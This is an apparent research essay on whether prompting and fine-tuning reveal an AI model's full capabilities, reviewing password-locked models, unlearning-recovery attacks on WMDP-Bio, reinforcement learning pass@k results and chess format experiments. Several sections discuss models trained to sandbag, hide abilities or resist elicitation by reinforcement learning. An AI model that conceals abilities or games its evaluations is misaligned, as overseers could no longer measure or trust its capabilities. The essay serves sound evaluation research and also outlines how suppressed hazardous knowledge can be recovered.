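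3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of the share of prompts above it.
4. Extend the line to the much smaller shares that matter in a larger set of prompts.

The straight line comes from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums. Under fairly general conditions, the far end of a distribution approaches one of three standard shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape, which makes the line approximately straight.

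Let Q(n) be the probability that only one prompt in n reaches or exceeds. The line then gives

log(1/n) = aψ + b

where a is negative. Solving for ψ and converting back to a probability gives

−log Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

with k = −1/a and C = e^(b/a). Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −log Q(n) by the same factor.

For example, suppose that one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴·⁵. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter. If it shrinks by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in prompts, the best prompt in 10,000 should succeed about once in 2,400 attempts, and the best in 100,000 about once in 340. A tester who took a single response from each of the first 1,000 prompts would almost certainly see no successes, but could estimate these higher rates from the prompts' elicitation probabilities.

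Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for hazardous chemical and biological information, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them. They used samples of 100, 500 or 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability in sets of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the measured value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they forecast misuse across 90,000 prompts from a sample of 900.

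A factor of ten is a wide margin, and the average error was even larger, at 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average and the 72% describe the same forecasts, the ones outside a factor of ten must have been wrong by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude, or about 3,000-fold. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a line fitted to ten points is sensitive to which prompts were sampled.

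The direction of the error matters more for an upper bound, because a forecast that is too low fails as a bound. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time. This is evidence against using a normal distribution to predict the best untried prompt's score, as the estimate for 1,000 rewordings did.

The method shares the main weakness of the count of failures, which is the assumption that prompts in the test and in use come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues limited these tests to people who don't adapt their requests to the model's responses. If users discover a new kind of prompt, the old line no longer applies.

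The method is also difficult to use for bounding an ability. Jones and colleagues forecast whether a model would produce unwanted responses, not how well it would do on difficult tasks. For a hard problem with a long solution, the tester may never sample a success, and so can't estimate its probability by sampling. The probability of one known solution is easy to calculate, but it leaves out every other correct solution, so it may be far below the model's overall chance of success. The method is more promising for problems with short answers, or for tasks that a model already completes once in a few thousand attempts.

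### Testing predictions of the best prompt

To test whether anyone can predict the best untried prompt, researchers would need to make predictions before the search and then check them. They could start with several models of different ages, including current ones, and sort a large collection of prompts into dataset examples, the model's own solutions, plain questions, requests for reasoning and optimizer-written instructions.

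One team would see the results for some of these prompts and predict the best score that a second team could reach in a stated number of attempts. The second team would search for the best prompt without knowing the prediction. Both teams would use the same set of questions, and the researchers would test the winning prompt on a different set.

In one version of this experiment, the second team uses only kinds of prompt that the first team has seen. In the other, it can also use kinds that the first team has not seen. A prediction based on Mathstral's results with dataset examples would have been good in the first version and about twelve points too low in the second.

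If predictions hold in the first version but fail in the second, a tester could use them to bound the effect of rewording but would need a separate margin for new kinds of prompt. If they hold in both versions across several generations of models, a few-shot score plus a modest margin could be a credible upper bound on the score someone could get by prompting alone. The results should also include searches that adapt to the model's responses, because a prediction that holds only for randomly sampled prompts would not cover the people trying hardest to prove it wrong.

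## Whether fine-tuning reveals an ability or creates one

Someone who can change a model's weights can also raise its score by fine-tuning it. Suppose a model scores 10% on a few-shot test and 80% after fine-tuning. Either the first test missed an ability the model already had, or fine-tuning created that ability. The test underestimated the original model only if the ability was already there. If fine-tuning created it, 10% was a fair result, though a poor guide to what further training could do.

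The difference also affects who could use the ability. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) points out that people with little data or computing power may be able to bring out a latent ability, one that a model has but doesn't show. Teaching a model a new ability takes more information. Scores alone don't separate the two cases, because a model with a latent ability and a model without it can start from the same score and both improve with training.

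### Hiding an ability behind a password

Researchers can avoid this problem by hiding an ability in a model themselves, so they know it is there. To train their password-locked models, Greenblatt and colleagues paired each problem with a strong model's answer when the password appeared both before and after the problem, and with a weak model's answer when it didn't.

In the programming experiment, the strong answers came from a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model fine-tuned on GPT-4's solutions. The weak answers came from Pythia-1B, a much weaker model with a billion parameters. The DeepSeek model was then trained on a mixture of the two. The password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" Most of the prompts with weak answers contained a different phrase instead, such as "Swordfish are the best fish", so the model had to learn that particular password.

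Greenblatt and colleagues tried to recover the hidden ability without the password on four tasks: 3,837 programming problems, 12,500 math problems, 3,726 pieces of faulty code whose mistake the model had to explain, and 15,439 MMLU questions. On the three tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations were not much better than four. MMLU required a few hundred demonstrations. They suggest that a full written solution gives the model more information than the letter of a multiple-choice answer does, and is harder to memorize.

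The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When the demonstrations came from Llama-7B, a weaker model, the locked models ended up better than Llama-7B but often far below what they could do with the password. Adding more of these demonstrations didn't close the gap. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens the conclusions of tests such as Anthropic's 2024 evaluation of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude. On the task of explaining mistakes, even good reference answers left a large gap, probably because the locked model couldn't imitate them well. That gap closed when the demonstrations came from the strong model itself.

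Training on demonstrations from one category of math also restored performance in the others. When Greenblatt and colleagues locked both the programming and math abilities of one model behind a password, training on demonstrations of one raised its score on the other, even when each had its own password.

### Rewards without demonstrations

If nobody can write a good demonstration, testers may still be able to recognize a good answer and reward it. Greenblatt and colleagues tried several kinds of reinforcement learning. In the simplest, they had the locked model answer 640 problems, trained it on 64 of its best answers, and repeated the process 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and in explaining mistakes.

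Reinforcement learning worked much less well in math, because the locked model was imitating Pythia-1B, which almost never solves those problems. With a model locked to produce random tokens, there were no good answers to reward. Over 50 rounds, the model gives 32,000 answers. If one in a thousand is correct at the start, the testers will soon have successes to train on, but if one in a million is correct, they have only about a 3% chance of seeing a correct answer. A few mediocre demonstrations before the reinforcement learning helped a good deal, since they made successes more common.

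### How far the locked models generalize

These experiments show that fine-tuning can reveal an ability that a few-shot test missed. They don't show how often an ordinary model scores low despite having the ability being tested, since Greenblatt and colleagues gave the model the ability and then trained the model to hide it.

The lock may also have been shallow, because the researchers added it at the end of training. To check this, they trained small transformers to apply a sequence of simple functions to four digits. Some models learned the task before the lock, while others trained on locked data from the beginning. Unlocking the second group took two to four times as much data, but still fairly little.

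Greenblatt and colleagues also fine-tuned the locked models on a few of the *weak* model's answers, and accuracy rose slightly on two of the four main tasks. Those answers could hardly have taught the ability, so the training must have weakened the lock. They found the effect too small to explain much of the gain from good demonstrations, but it suggests that these locks were easier to break than a more deliberate one might be.

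They list several other differences from natural cases. A lock can be a simple rule about one phrase, whereas an ordinary model may fail for reasons that depend on the context in complicated ways. Their locked models were trained on the strong answers during locking, which may have made those answers unusually easy to recover. One demonstration may do much less in an ordinary model that was never trained on the task in that form. They therefore consider their results more informative about deliberate sandbagging than about unintentional failures.

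*The Elicitation Game*, which tested more methods on models with hidden abilities, also found that fine-tuning worked best. Few-shot prompting and prefilling, in which the tester writes the beginning of the model's answer, did reasonably well. Few-shot prompting can therefore reveal an ability that someone has hidden, depending on how they hid it.

### Training a hundred parameters

For a model that nobody has locked, the size of the change needed to raise its score may offer a clue. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, a paper from 2025, treats elicitation as fine-tuning with a limit on how much information training can put into the model. The researchers enforced the limit by training only a small number of randomly chosen parameters and leaving the rest fixed. They measured the result as

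share of the gap recovered = (score with few parameters trained − original score) / (score after full fine-tuning − original score)

Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half the gap between a model's original score and its score after full fine-tuning, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. If a model scores 20% at first and 80% after full fine-tuning, recovering half the gap takes it to 50%. The pattern held across task types, model families and model sizes.

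The argument that such a gain must come from a latent ability rests on how little information 100 parameters can hold. At 16 bits each, they hold at most 1,600 bits, or 200 bytes, about as much as two sentences of text. Building an ability to read a passage and answer questions about it would take far more information than that, so the fixed parameters must supply nearly all of the ability. The researchers also picked the 100 parameters at random, so the gain can't have come from searching the network for parameters with an unusual effect.

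I think the counting argument is sound, but a small change shows only that the parts of an ability were already in the network. It leaves open whether any prompt could have made the model combine them. A 200-byte program can sort a list if the programming language already has loops and comparisons. Similarly, a small change might connect skills that the network has but has never combined. GPT-4's altered sums were a simple case of this.

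Formatting errors may also account for most of the gap between prompted and fine-tuned scores. Qwen2.5 scored badly on GSM8K because it left out the dataset's answer marker, so teaching it the marker would have closed nearly all of the gap without improving its arithmetic. Testers should remove formatting errors from the original score before using parameter counts as evidence of a latent skill.

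A large count is even harder to interpret. The paper's figures are upper bounds on the number of parameters needed, because a better method or a luckier choice might have reached the same score with fewer. If training a million parameters brings a model to a certain score, the training may have created an ability, or it may have revealed an existing one inefficiently.

### Facts that a model has stored but can't use

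Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers*, studied a case that fits neither description well. An example is the prompt "Niagara Falls, Canada. Colosseum, Italy. Parthenon," whose correct continuation is "Greece". The model needs the fact that the Parthenon is in Greece, but it also has to infer from the examples that the answer should be a country rather than, say, a date.

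They built an artificial version of this task so that they would know everything in the training data. It had 256 subjects with eight kinds of attribute each. In the pre-training text, filler tokens separated each subject from its attribute. The statistical pattern of the filler differed for each kind of attribute, so it indicated the relation between the two, as a phrase such as "is located in" would. A two-layer transformer learned the facts and could recall them after the right filler. Its accuracy was close to zero when it was prompted with bare pairs like those in the Parthenon prompt.

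Vasudeva and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on prompts made of pairs, using only half of the subjects. It learned to complete such prompts for the other half too. The fine-tuning data didn't contain the facts about those subjects, so the model must have learned them in pre-training. Fine-tuning taught it to infer from the examples which kind of fact to retrieve.

This also worked when the fine-tuning prompts had one to five filler tokens between subject and attribute. These were too few to identify the kind of attribute reliably, so the model had to rely on the other pairs in the prompt. It then did the same on prompts with no filler.

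A mathematical analysis of a simpler network shows how the division of labor could arise. One attention head finds the subject and rules out attributes that don't belong to it. Another promotes all attributes of the right kind, and together the two heads leave only the correct one. Before fine-tuning, the second head needs a token that names the kind of attribute. Fine-tuning trains it to use the attributes in the examples instead and leaves the first head's stored facts unchanged. Under certain assumptions about the data, one or two training steps are enough.

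Those assumptions require every attribute value to appear somewhere in the fine-tuning data. The model could learn about the Parthenon without seeing it in that data, but only if "Greece" appeared there with some other landmark.

Whether fine-tuning revealed or created an ability here depends on which ability the tester has in mind. The model already had the facts, and a prompt with the right filler brought them out. But as far as the tests showed, it couldn't answer from example pairs. The near-zero few-shot score reflected that inability and badly underestimated what the model knew. A real language model will have read many lists of pairs in training, so it probably wouldn't fail on the Parthenon. But it could well have facts stored in one form that it can't yet use in another.

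### Does reinforcement learning add to reasoning?

The same dispute has arisen over the training behind reasoning models. A common method gives the model a problem, samples several solutions, and rewards those with the right final answer or with code that passes a set of tests. This often raises scores a great deal. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether the trained models could solve problems that their base models couldn't.

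They used pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Sampling exactly k answers gives a noisy figure, so they sampled a larger number n, counted the c correct ones, and calculated the chance that a random k of the n would include a success:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, and the result is averaged over all problems. If 2 of 128 answers to a problem are right, pass@1 is 1.6% and pass@64 is about 75%.

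The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B, a base model from 2024, over the course of one run of reinforcement learning on 2,000 competition-level math problems. The test set had 821 other problems. All figures are percentages.

| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | Test problems, 1 attempt | Test problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
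| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

After training, the model's score on test problems nearly tripled with one attempt but fell by about five points with 256 attempts. Yue and colleagues conclude that training made the model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but that it lost some of the rarer ones. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 contest problems, the base model solved 23 at least once. The trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

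Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base model's results. For 24 of the 25 hardest GSM8K problems it solved, at least one of its solutions had valid reasoning. The pattern was similar in programming, where passing all the tests by guessing is nearly impossible.

In these tests, Yue and colleagues gave the base and trained models the same prompt, with no worked examples, so that examples wouldn't affect the comparison. The base model's 10.2% is therefore a zero-shot score, and a better prompt might also have produced part of the gain from training.

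The paper's own data include exceptions to its general claim that base models overtake trained ones. Models trained with six different algorithms were each compared with the base model at 256 attempts. On MATH500, an easier set of 500 problems, all six solved between one and six more problems than the base model. Three were also ahead on the harder test set, though the best reached only 69.7% against the base model's 69.1%. In a group of about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved one that its starting model had not. These differences are so small that "about level" would often describe the trained models better than "worse".

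A deeper difficulty is that the result depends on the choice of 256 attempts. Any model that gives every token some probability will solve any problem with enough attempts, so "the base model can solve it" has to mean within some practical number. A base model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts has only a 2.5% chance of solving it in 256. If training raised its success rate to one in two, the ability would look new at k = 256, but at k = 100,000 the base model would appear to have had it already.

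*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues the opposite, that reinforcement learning with a curriculum can extend a model's reasoning beyond that of the base model. A curriculum presents problems in a planned order, usually from easy to hard. Suppose a problem has two steps, and the model gets each right 1% of the time, independently. It then solves the whole problem once in 10,000 attempts, so training that samples eight attempts would almost never find a success to reward. If easier problems first raise each step to 50%, the model will solve the hard one a quarter of the time, which is often enough for training to reward. ProRL, short for prolonged reinforcement learning, is another reply to Yue and colleagues, who had left open whether a model trained for much longer would eventually overtake the base model.

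The same paper found that training on a much stronger model's solutions did extend what a model could solve. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which was trained on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, clearly beat its base model at every number of attempts. Reinforcement learning can only reward what a model already produces, while a stronger model's solutions can contain something it would almost never have written.

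The score of 10.2% was about right for someone who gets one attempt with that prompt and can't check the answer, and reinforcement learning made the model substantially more useful to that person. The score was 59 points too low for someone who can check 256 answers, even before reinforcement learning. The evidence supports Yue and colleagues best if "ability" means what the model can do with many attempts and a reliable way to pick out the right answer.

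### How much the model had to learn

Testers who see a score rise after fine-tuning can look at how much data it took, but the number of examples is a poor measure of that. The locked models needed one programming solution but hundreds of MMLU answers, although they already had both abilities. An MMLU answer is a choice among four letters, so it carries at most two bits of information, far less than a page of code.

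Donoway and colleagues therefore count bits. Before the model trains on each example, they record how many bits it needs to encode the right answer. They call their measure excess description length:

EDL = (total bits for the n training answers) − n × (average bits for a new answer after training)

Suppose 100 training answers took 40 bits in total to encode, and the finished model needs 0.1 bits for each new one. The EDL is then 40 − (100 × 0.1) = 30 bits, which is how much the model learned that helps it with new cases. If the training answers are random, nothing the model learns from them helps with new cases, and the expected EDL is zero.

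If a model can already do a task, a single example may be enough to show which task the tester wants. The question "What is 2 + 2?" could call for "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2", and one solved example shows which. Further examples then help less and less. If the model has to learn a task with many parts, the gain per example can rise at first, because the model can't do much until the examples have covered most of the parts. If each example shows one of 100 equally common parts, it takes about 519 random examples on average to cover them all.

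*Bits That Count* applies EDL to several families of models and reports that revealing an ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level. However, EDL depends on the training procedure, and Donoway and colleagues have worked it out only for supervised fine-tuning. Learning a format also produces a quick early gain that can look like a revealed skill, so they recommend scoring only the part of the output that contains the answer.

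### Untrained items and control models

Transfer to items outside the training data is strong evidence that a model already had an ability when those items are independent of the training items. Nobody can work out where the Parthenon is from the location of the Colosseum, so a model that answers correctly after training on other landmarks must already have contained that information. Transfer is weaker evidence for procedures, because a model that learns column addition from one set of numbers should be able to add others, whether or not it could add before. The transfer from one category of math to another in the locked models would therefore be weak evidence if Greenblatt and colleagues hadn't already known what the models could do.

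A control model that lacks the ability makes these results easier to interpret. Testers would give the tested model and the control the same examples, train the same number of parameters in each, and compare how fast their scores rise. If training on four examples raises the tested model's score from 5% to 60% but leaves the control's at 5%, the examples alone can't account for the gain.

The password experiment included something close to this. Before using Pythia-1B as the weak model, Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned it on the strong model's answers to a tenth of the problems (about 380 in programming and 1,250 in math). It stayed weak, while the locked DeepSeek model often recovered most of its performance from one demonstration. But Pythia-1B is much smaller and may learn more slowly.

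A better control is the same model before it acquired the ability. Donoway and colleagues preview an experiment that first trained models on a skill, such as multiplication written with an operator symbol, and then fine-tuned them on a related task. The earlier training cut the information needed for the second task by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. This is good evidence that the amount of information needed depends on what a model has already learned, since the comparison changes little else.

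Testers of a finished commercial model rarely have a similar model that lacks the ability. An earlier checkpoint from the same training run might work, if the developer kept one and the ability appeared late. Otherwise, they could invent a task of similar difficulty and answer length, which the model can't have seen before, and fine-tune the model on it. If learning the real task takes as much information as learning the invented one, the training probably taught the model most of what it needed. If it takes a hundredth as much, the few-shot test very likely missed something the model had already learned.

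## Whether a fine-tuned score is a ceiling

Fine-tuning usually raises a model's score, whether it reveals an ability or creates one. A tester who can't try every prompt might therefore fine-tune the model and treat the new score as an upper bound. The tester's reasoning would be that training pushes a model toward the right answers harder than a prompt can, so prompting alone should not score higher.

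Part of this is true by definition. Let F be the set of permitted training runs, including the "run" that changes nothing. Then

max s(f(M), p) over all f in F and p in P ≥ max s(M, p) over all p in P

because leaving the model alone is one of the options on the left. The most that anyone could get by training and prompting together is at least as high as the most that anyone could get by prompting. But testers never measure the left-hand side. They carry out one training run, f₀, and use one prompt, p₀, so s(f₀(M), p₀) is just another lower bound on it. Nothing in the definitions puts that score above the best prompted one, and only experiments can show how often it is.

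A tester might also hope that a fine-tuned score bounds what others could reach by fine-tuning, but that stronger claim needs different evidence.

### Recovering knowledge that training had suppressed

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether changing a model can substitute for prompts that nobody has tried. They compared this to engineering, where a building has to withstand loads several times greater than it will bear in use.

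They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta released in 2024, and applied unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge and leave everything else intact. They targeted the knowledge measured by WMDP-Bio, a set of four-option questions on biology that someone could misuse. They used eight unlearning methods, saved eight versions of the model during each, and added one version that other researchers had published, for a total of 65.

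They then tried eleven methods of recovering the knowledge. Five searched for better prompts, and the other six changed the model by altering its internal activity, removing some of its weights or fine-tuning it. Each prompt method had to find a single addition to the prompt that helped on all the questions, so that a higher score would reflect recovered knowledge and not a trick that forced a particular answer.

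The table shows the share of questions that three of the models answered correctly. Guessing would earn about 0.25.

| Model | Ordinary test | Best prompt method | Best change to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| After random misdirection (RMU) | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| After representation rerouting (RR) | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 |

Changing the model recovered 40 points after rerouting and 31 after random misdirection, so rerouting had removed the knowledge less thoroughly. A tester who used only prompts would have concluded the opposite, because prompts recovered just two points after rerouting.

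Rerouting had also looked nearly perfect by the measure that Che and colleagues used to compare unlearning methods:

unlearning score = (drop on WMDP-Bio − drop in general ability) / (original WMDP-Bio score − score from guessing)

A score of 1 means the model can only guess about the unwanted subject and is as good as before at everything else. Rerouting lowered the WMDP-Bio score by 0.44 and general ability by about 0.01. That gives it a score of 0.43/0.45, or 0.96, even though the knowledge could still be recovered.

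For their main result, Che and colleagues compared the better of two fine-tuning methods with the best of the five prompt methods across all 65 versions. Fine-tuning raised the score by at least as much as prompting did on 64 of them.

In a harder test, researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute tried to recover the knowledge with their own prompt methods, which they didn't disclose to the rest of the team. Fine-tuning matched or beat these methods on 60 of the 65 versions. This is the more useful figure because a bound has to hold against methods the tester doesn't know about. The five exceptions are 7.7% of the versions, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 3% to 17%. The true uncertainty is larger because all 65 versions descend from one model, and most come in groups of eight that share a training run.

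There is some reason to expect new prompt methods to behave like old ones. The results of the five prompt methods rose and fell together, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.97, and three underlying patterns accounted for 89% of the variation across all eleven methods. If most methods exploit the same few weaknesses, testers don't need to know every method to estimate how much a new one would recover. Che and colleagues also predicted the best prompt method's result more accurately after adding results from changing the model. With four predictors, the correlation between predicted and actual results rose from 0.77 to 0.83.

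### What short training runs leave open

The fine-tuned score is not a ceiling for the original model. Prompts reached 0.75, but no change to the model got above 0.71. The gap is only four points, but it matters because the original is the only model in the table whose knowledge nobody had tried to suppress, and most models that testers have to judge are like it in that respect.

The training data may explain the failure. The prompt methods could adjust to 64 sample questions from WMDP-Bio, while the fine-tuning used text from biology papers, so only the prompts could pick up the style of the test. Training on similar questions might well have pushed the fine-tuned score above 0.75, but we can't tell from this experiment.

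Unlearned models are also unusually easy cases for fine-tuning. For six of the eight methods, a single training step on biology text chosen to leave out the hazardous material raised the WMDP-Bio score by more than 25 points. The step must therefore have uncovered knowledge that was still in the weights. For every method that left the model's general ability intact, some change to the model raised the score by more than 30 points. These models resemble the password-locked ones, in which a small amount of training hides an otherwise complete ability. A model that fails at a long task because it has never learned to recover from its mistakes has no such hidden ability for fine-tuning to uncover.

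One unlearning method, TAR, did resist fine-tuning, as it was designed to. Only one of nine fine-tuning runs raised the score by more than 10 points, and the highest score from any change to the model was 0.36. But TAR had also cut the model's score on a conversation test from 0.78 to 0.12, so the model could barely write fluently.

A score of 0.36 also doesn't bound what a longer run would recover. Che and colleagues describe their runs as lasting at most 16 steps on at most 128 examples, although their list of settings includes a few of 25 or 50 steps on 400 examples. Such small runs strengthen the comparison with prompts, because they show how little effort fine-tuning took. The automated prompt searches ran the model between 630 and 25,600 times, while a fine-tuning run needed at most 16 passes by the paper's count. But the small runs are a serious weakness if the fine-tuned score is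 meant to be a ceiling. A score after 50 steps is a lower bound on the score after 5,000, and someone who has downloaded the weights can train for as long as they can pay for it.

The ceiling may not apply to other tests either. Scores on WMDP-Bio had a correlation of 0.64 with scores on the AI Security Institute's separate set of questions about biology that could be misused. After Che and colleagues accounted for that correlation, the gains from most of their methods on WMDP-Bio did little to predict results on the institute's questions. They also note that all their models came from one 8-billion-parameter model and that other models may behave differently.

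They repeated the comparison with nine versions of the same model that differed in how they handled harmful requests, eight of them trained to refuse. Fine-tuning again tended to be more effective than prompts. But this comparison measured what the models would agree to do, so it is weaker evidence about what they were able to do.

### The same chess moves in two layouts

Che and colleagues varied how they fine-tuned but didn't ask whether the layout of the training text matters. *Fine-tuning is not sufficient for capability elicitation* (Chapman, 2024) covers this question, using chess and gpt-3.5-turbo, the chat version of GPT-3.5.

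The model saw a chess game in progress and had to give the next move. One layout listed all the moves so far in a single block of standard notation, such as "1. e4 e5 2. Qh5 Nc6 3. Bc4". In the other, each move was a separate chat message, with the user sending the opponent's moves and the model sending its own. A person who could play from one layout would get used to the other within a minute.

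Chapman drew positions from about 6,000 games between people, 500 between different levels of the chess program Stockfish, and 300 played by versions of GPT-3.5. Chapman mainly measured how often the model chose an illegal move. For legal moves, Chapman also measured how much worse they left the position than Stockfish's move would have.

Before any fine-tuning, small changes to the prompt greatly changed how often the model made illegal moves. Among prompts that reliably produced a chess move, the best gave illegal moves about 5% of the time and the worst a little over 25%. A sibling model, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which continues text instead of holding a conversation, made illegal moves about 0.25% of the time as Black and 0.1% as White. If errors are independent, a model with a 5% error rate would play 40 moves without an illegal one about 13% of the time, and a model with a 0.25% error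 rate would do so about 90% of the time.

Chapman then fine-tuned the chat model separately for each prompt, using the best of several moves it had proposed. Training removed most of the differences caused by the wording of the instructions, but not the difference between the layouts. Models trained on the single block made clearly fewer illegal moves than models trained on separate messages. Their legal moves also seemed better, though this difference was less clear.

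The five models trained on the block also tended to choose the same moves, which suggests they had arrived at the same way of playing. The models trained on separate messages agreed with these five less often than the untrained model did when given the block. Chapman takes this as a sign that training on separate messages failed to bring out the skill that the block did. The sibling model played legal moves more consistently than any fine-tuned version in either layout, but it had different weights, so its play doesn't prove what the chat model could have done.

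Chapman concluded that a fine-tuned score is very weak evidence of what many people could achieve by fine-tuning the same model with their own formats. Suppose one format in fifty is much better than the rest. A tester who tries five formats has about a 10% chance of finding a good one, but if 200 groups each try one format, there is a 98% chance that at least one group will find a good one. The better format is easy to guess in chess, because game records have used it for more than a century, but for an agent task it may not be obvious to anyone.

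### Was the training too weak?

Two commenters on Chapman's post thought that the original title claimed too much. One of them, who had worked on the password-locked models, argued that Chapman might not have trained enough. GPT-3.5 had probably seen an enormous amount of chess in the standard notation, so it might need many more examples to learn an unusual layout, though the commenter would be surprised if it needed a huge number. In the password experiments, too few passes through the data or a badly chosen learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) had made fine-tuning look much weaker than it was. The commenter also asked how many examples Chapman had used and whether each set-up was run only once. They suspected that OpenAI's public fine-tuning service adjusts too small a part of the model.

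The post now has the narrower title this commenter proposed, *When fine-tuning fails to elicit GPT-3.5's chess abilities* (2024), which fits the evidence better. The experiment shows that one reasonable attempt at fine-tuning fell short of another, which refutes the idea that any competent fine-tuning run gives a ceiling. It doesn't show that the weaker layout would still have been behind after ten times as much training.

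Later work on another model gives the critics some support. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) used supervised fine-tuning alone to train a language model to play full games of chess, and it reached an Elo rating of 1788 against Stockfish, the level of a strong club player. *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* estimates that ChatGPT plays at about 1000 with the right prompt and plays legally for roughly the first 20 to 30 moves. But Zhang and colleagues used Forsyth-Edwards Notation, which records where every piece stands, so their model didn't have to work out the position from a list of moves. Their result is also consistent with Chapman's view that the layout matters.

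Prompting recovered a good deal of chess skill in GPT-4o, a newer chat model that, like most chat models, had played badly. Willison (2024), in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*, describes the experiments, which were run by the blogger Dynomight. GPT-4o played much better when given three examples of games in progress with a good reply, and also when told to repeat all the earlier moves before choosing the next. With prompts of this kind, it played almost as well as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. Dynomight also tried some fine-tuning, but Willison found the prompting results more convincing.

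In Chapman's tests, by contrast, adding three sample outputs to the instructions made the chat model that hadn't been fine-tuned much worse. The samples were single moves without a game, so they showed what an answer looks like but not how to choose one. One of them, "aRxd3#", wasn't correct notation. A tester who concluded from Chapman's prompts that examples don't help with chess would have missed most of what GPT-4o could do.

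Chapman then looked for the same effect outside chess by training GPT-4o-mini to judge the sentiment of 256 tweets. Chapman coded the answers in four ways, including "Positive" and "Negative", 1 and 0, and the arbitrary pair "Horizontal" and "Vertical". All four versions also worked on tweets in French. But when the instructions asked for the opposite of the usual answer, only the versions trained with the two natural codes ever gave it. A good score on items like the training data can therefore conceal a poor choice of format.

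This case was deliberately artificial, with instructions that hid the task's purpose. Chapman had hoped to find a published evaluation that a better format would overturn, but had not found one after five months. That is mild evidence that evaluators' fine-tuned scores depended less on format than the chess result suggests, or that good formats are hard to find.

### Abilities that testers planted themselves

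The tester knows the true ceiling of a password-locked model, whereas nobody knows it in chess. Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) used such models in *The Elicitation Game* to compare few-shot prompts, training that discourages refusals, and supervised fine-tuning on the task. Methods that changed the weights generally recovered the most capability, as in the experiments of Che and colleagues.

This only ranks the methods, though, and the best method can still fall short of the true ceiling, as it did when Greenblatt and colleagues trained password-locked models on a weaker model's demonstrations. A tester who didn't know about the password could easily have mistaken the level where those scores flattened out for the models' limit.

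The kind of fine-tuning also matters. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models that resisted elicitation by reinforcement learning, but supervised fine-tuning on example solutions quickly recovered the suppressed abilities.

### Conditions for a fair ceiling

Taken together, these experiments suggest that a fine-tuned score is a fair ceiling on what people could do with prompts alone if the following hold:

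- The demonstrations are at least as good as the performance that the ceiling is meant to rule out. If nobody can write such demonstrations, reinforcement learning can replace them only if the model sometimes succeeds.
- The training text resembles the test, and the tester has tried several layouts, not just several wordings. If two layouts give very different scores after training, a third might give a higher one.
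- The score has stopped rising as the tester adds examples and training steps, and it comes out about the same in repeated runs and with other learning rates.
- No known prompt gets a higher score from the original model. This check costs little, and it would have caught the failure on the original Llama.
- The claim covers the same number of attempts and the same tools as the test.

The last condition is easy to overlook, because training can raise a model's score on one attempt but lower its score on many, as Yue and colleagues found with Qwen2.5-7B. The trained model's score on one attempt would have been far too low a ceiling for someone who could check 256 answers from the untrained model.

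Even when all five hold, the tester should add a margin, though a smaller one than a few-shot score would need.

For people who can fine-tune the model themselves, the score can bound only what they will achieve with data no better and a budget no larger than the tester's.

### How to test a ceiling on a frontier model

The models in these comparisons were small or are now old, and in the two largest sets of results someone had deliberately suppressed the ability. A better test would use a current frontier model and tasks it does badly even though nobody has suppressed the ability. Only the developer or an auditor with the same access could run this test, because public fine-tuning services may change too little of the model.

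One team would pick many tasks on which the model's few-shot scores are low. For each task, it would fine-tune the model, meeting the conditions above as well as it could, and record a ceiling before the other teams began. A second team would then search for prompts for the original model, with a stated budget and without seeing the ceilings. Like the AI Security Institute's researchers, this team should be free to use methods unknown to the first team. A third team would fine-tune with ten times the budget and its own choice of data and layout.

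The developer would need a fairly large number of tasks. If the prompt team beat the ceiling on none of 59 independent tasks, the developer could say with 95% confidence that such ceilings fail on fewer than 5% of similar tasks, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. If some ceilings did fail, the developer could use the sizes of the overshoots to decide what margin to add. The team with the larger fine-tuning budget would probably beat more ceilings, and the difference between the two teams' counts would show how much less reliable a ceiling is once the weights are public.

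The tasks should also include some abilities that the developer has hidden behind a password. If fine-tuned scores are reliable ceilings for these abilities but often not for ordinary weaknesses, then the results from unlearned and locked models have made fine-tuning look more reliable than it is. If the scores are about equally reliable for both, testers could keep using deliberately hidden abilities, which are much easier to study, to check their methods on each new model.
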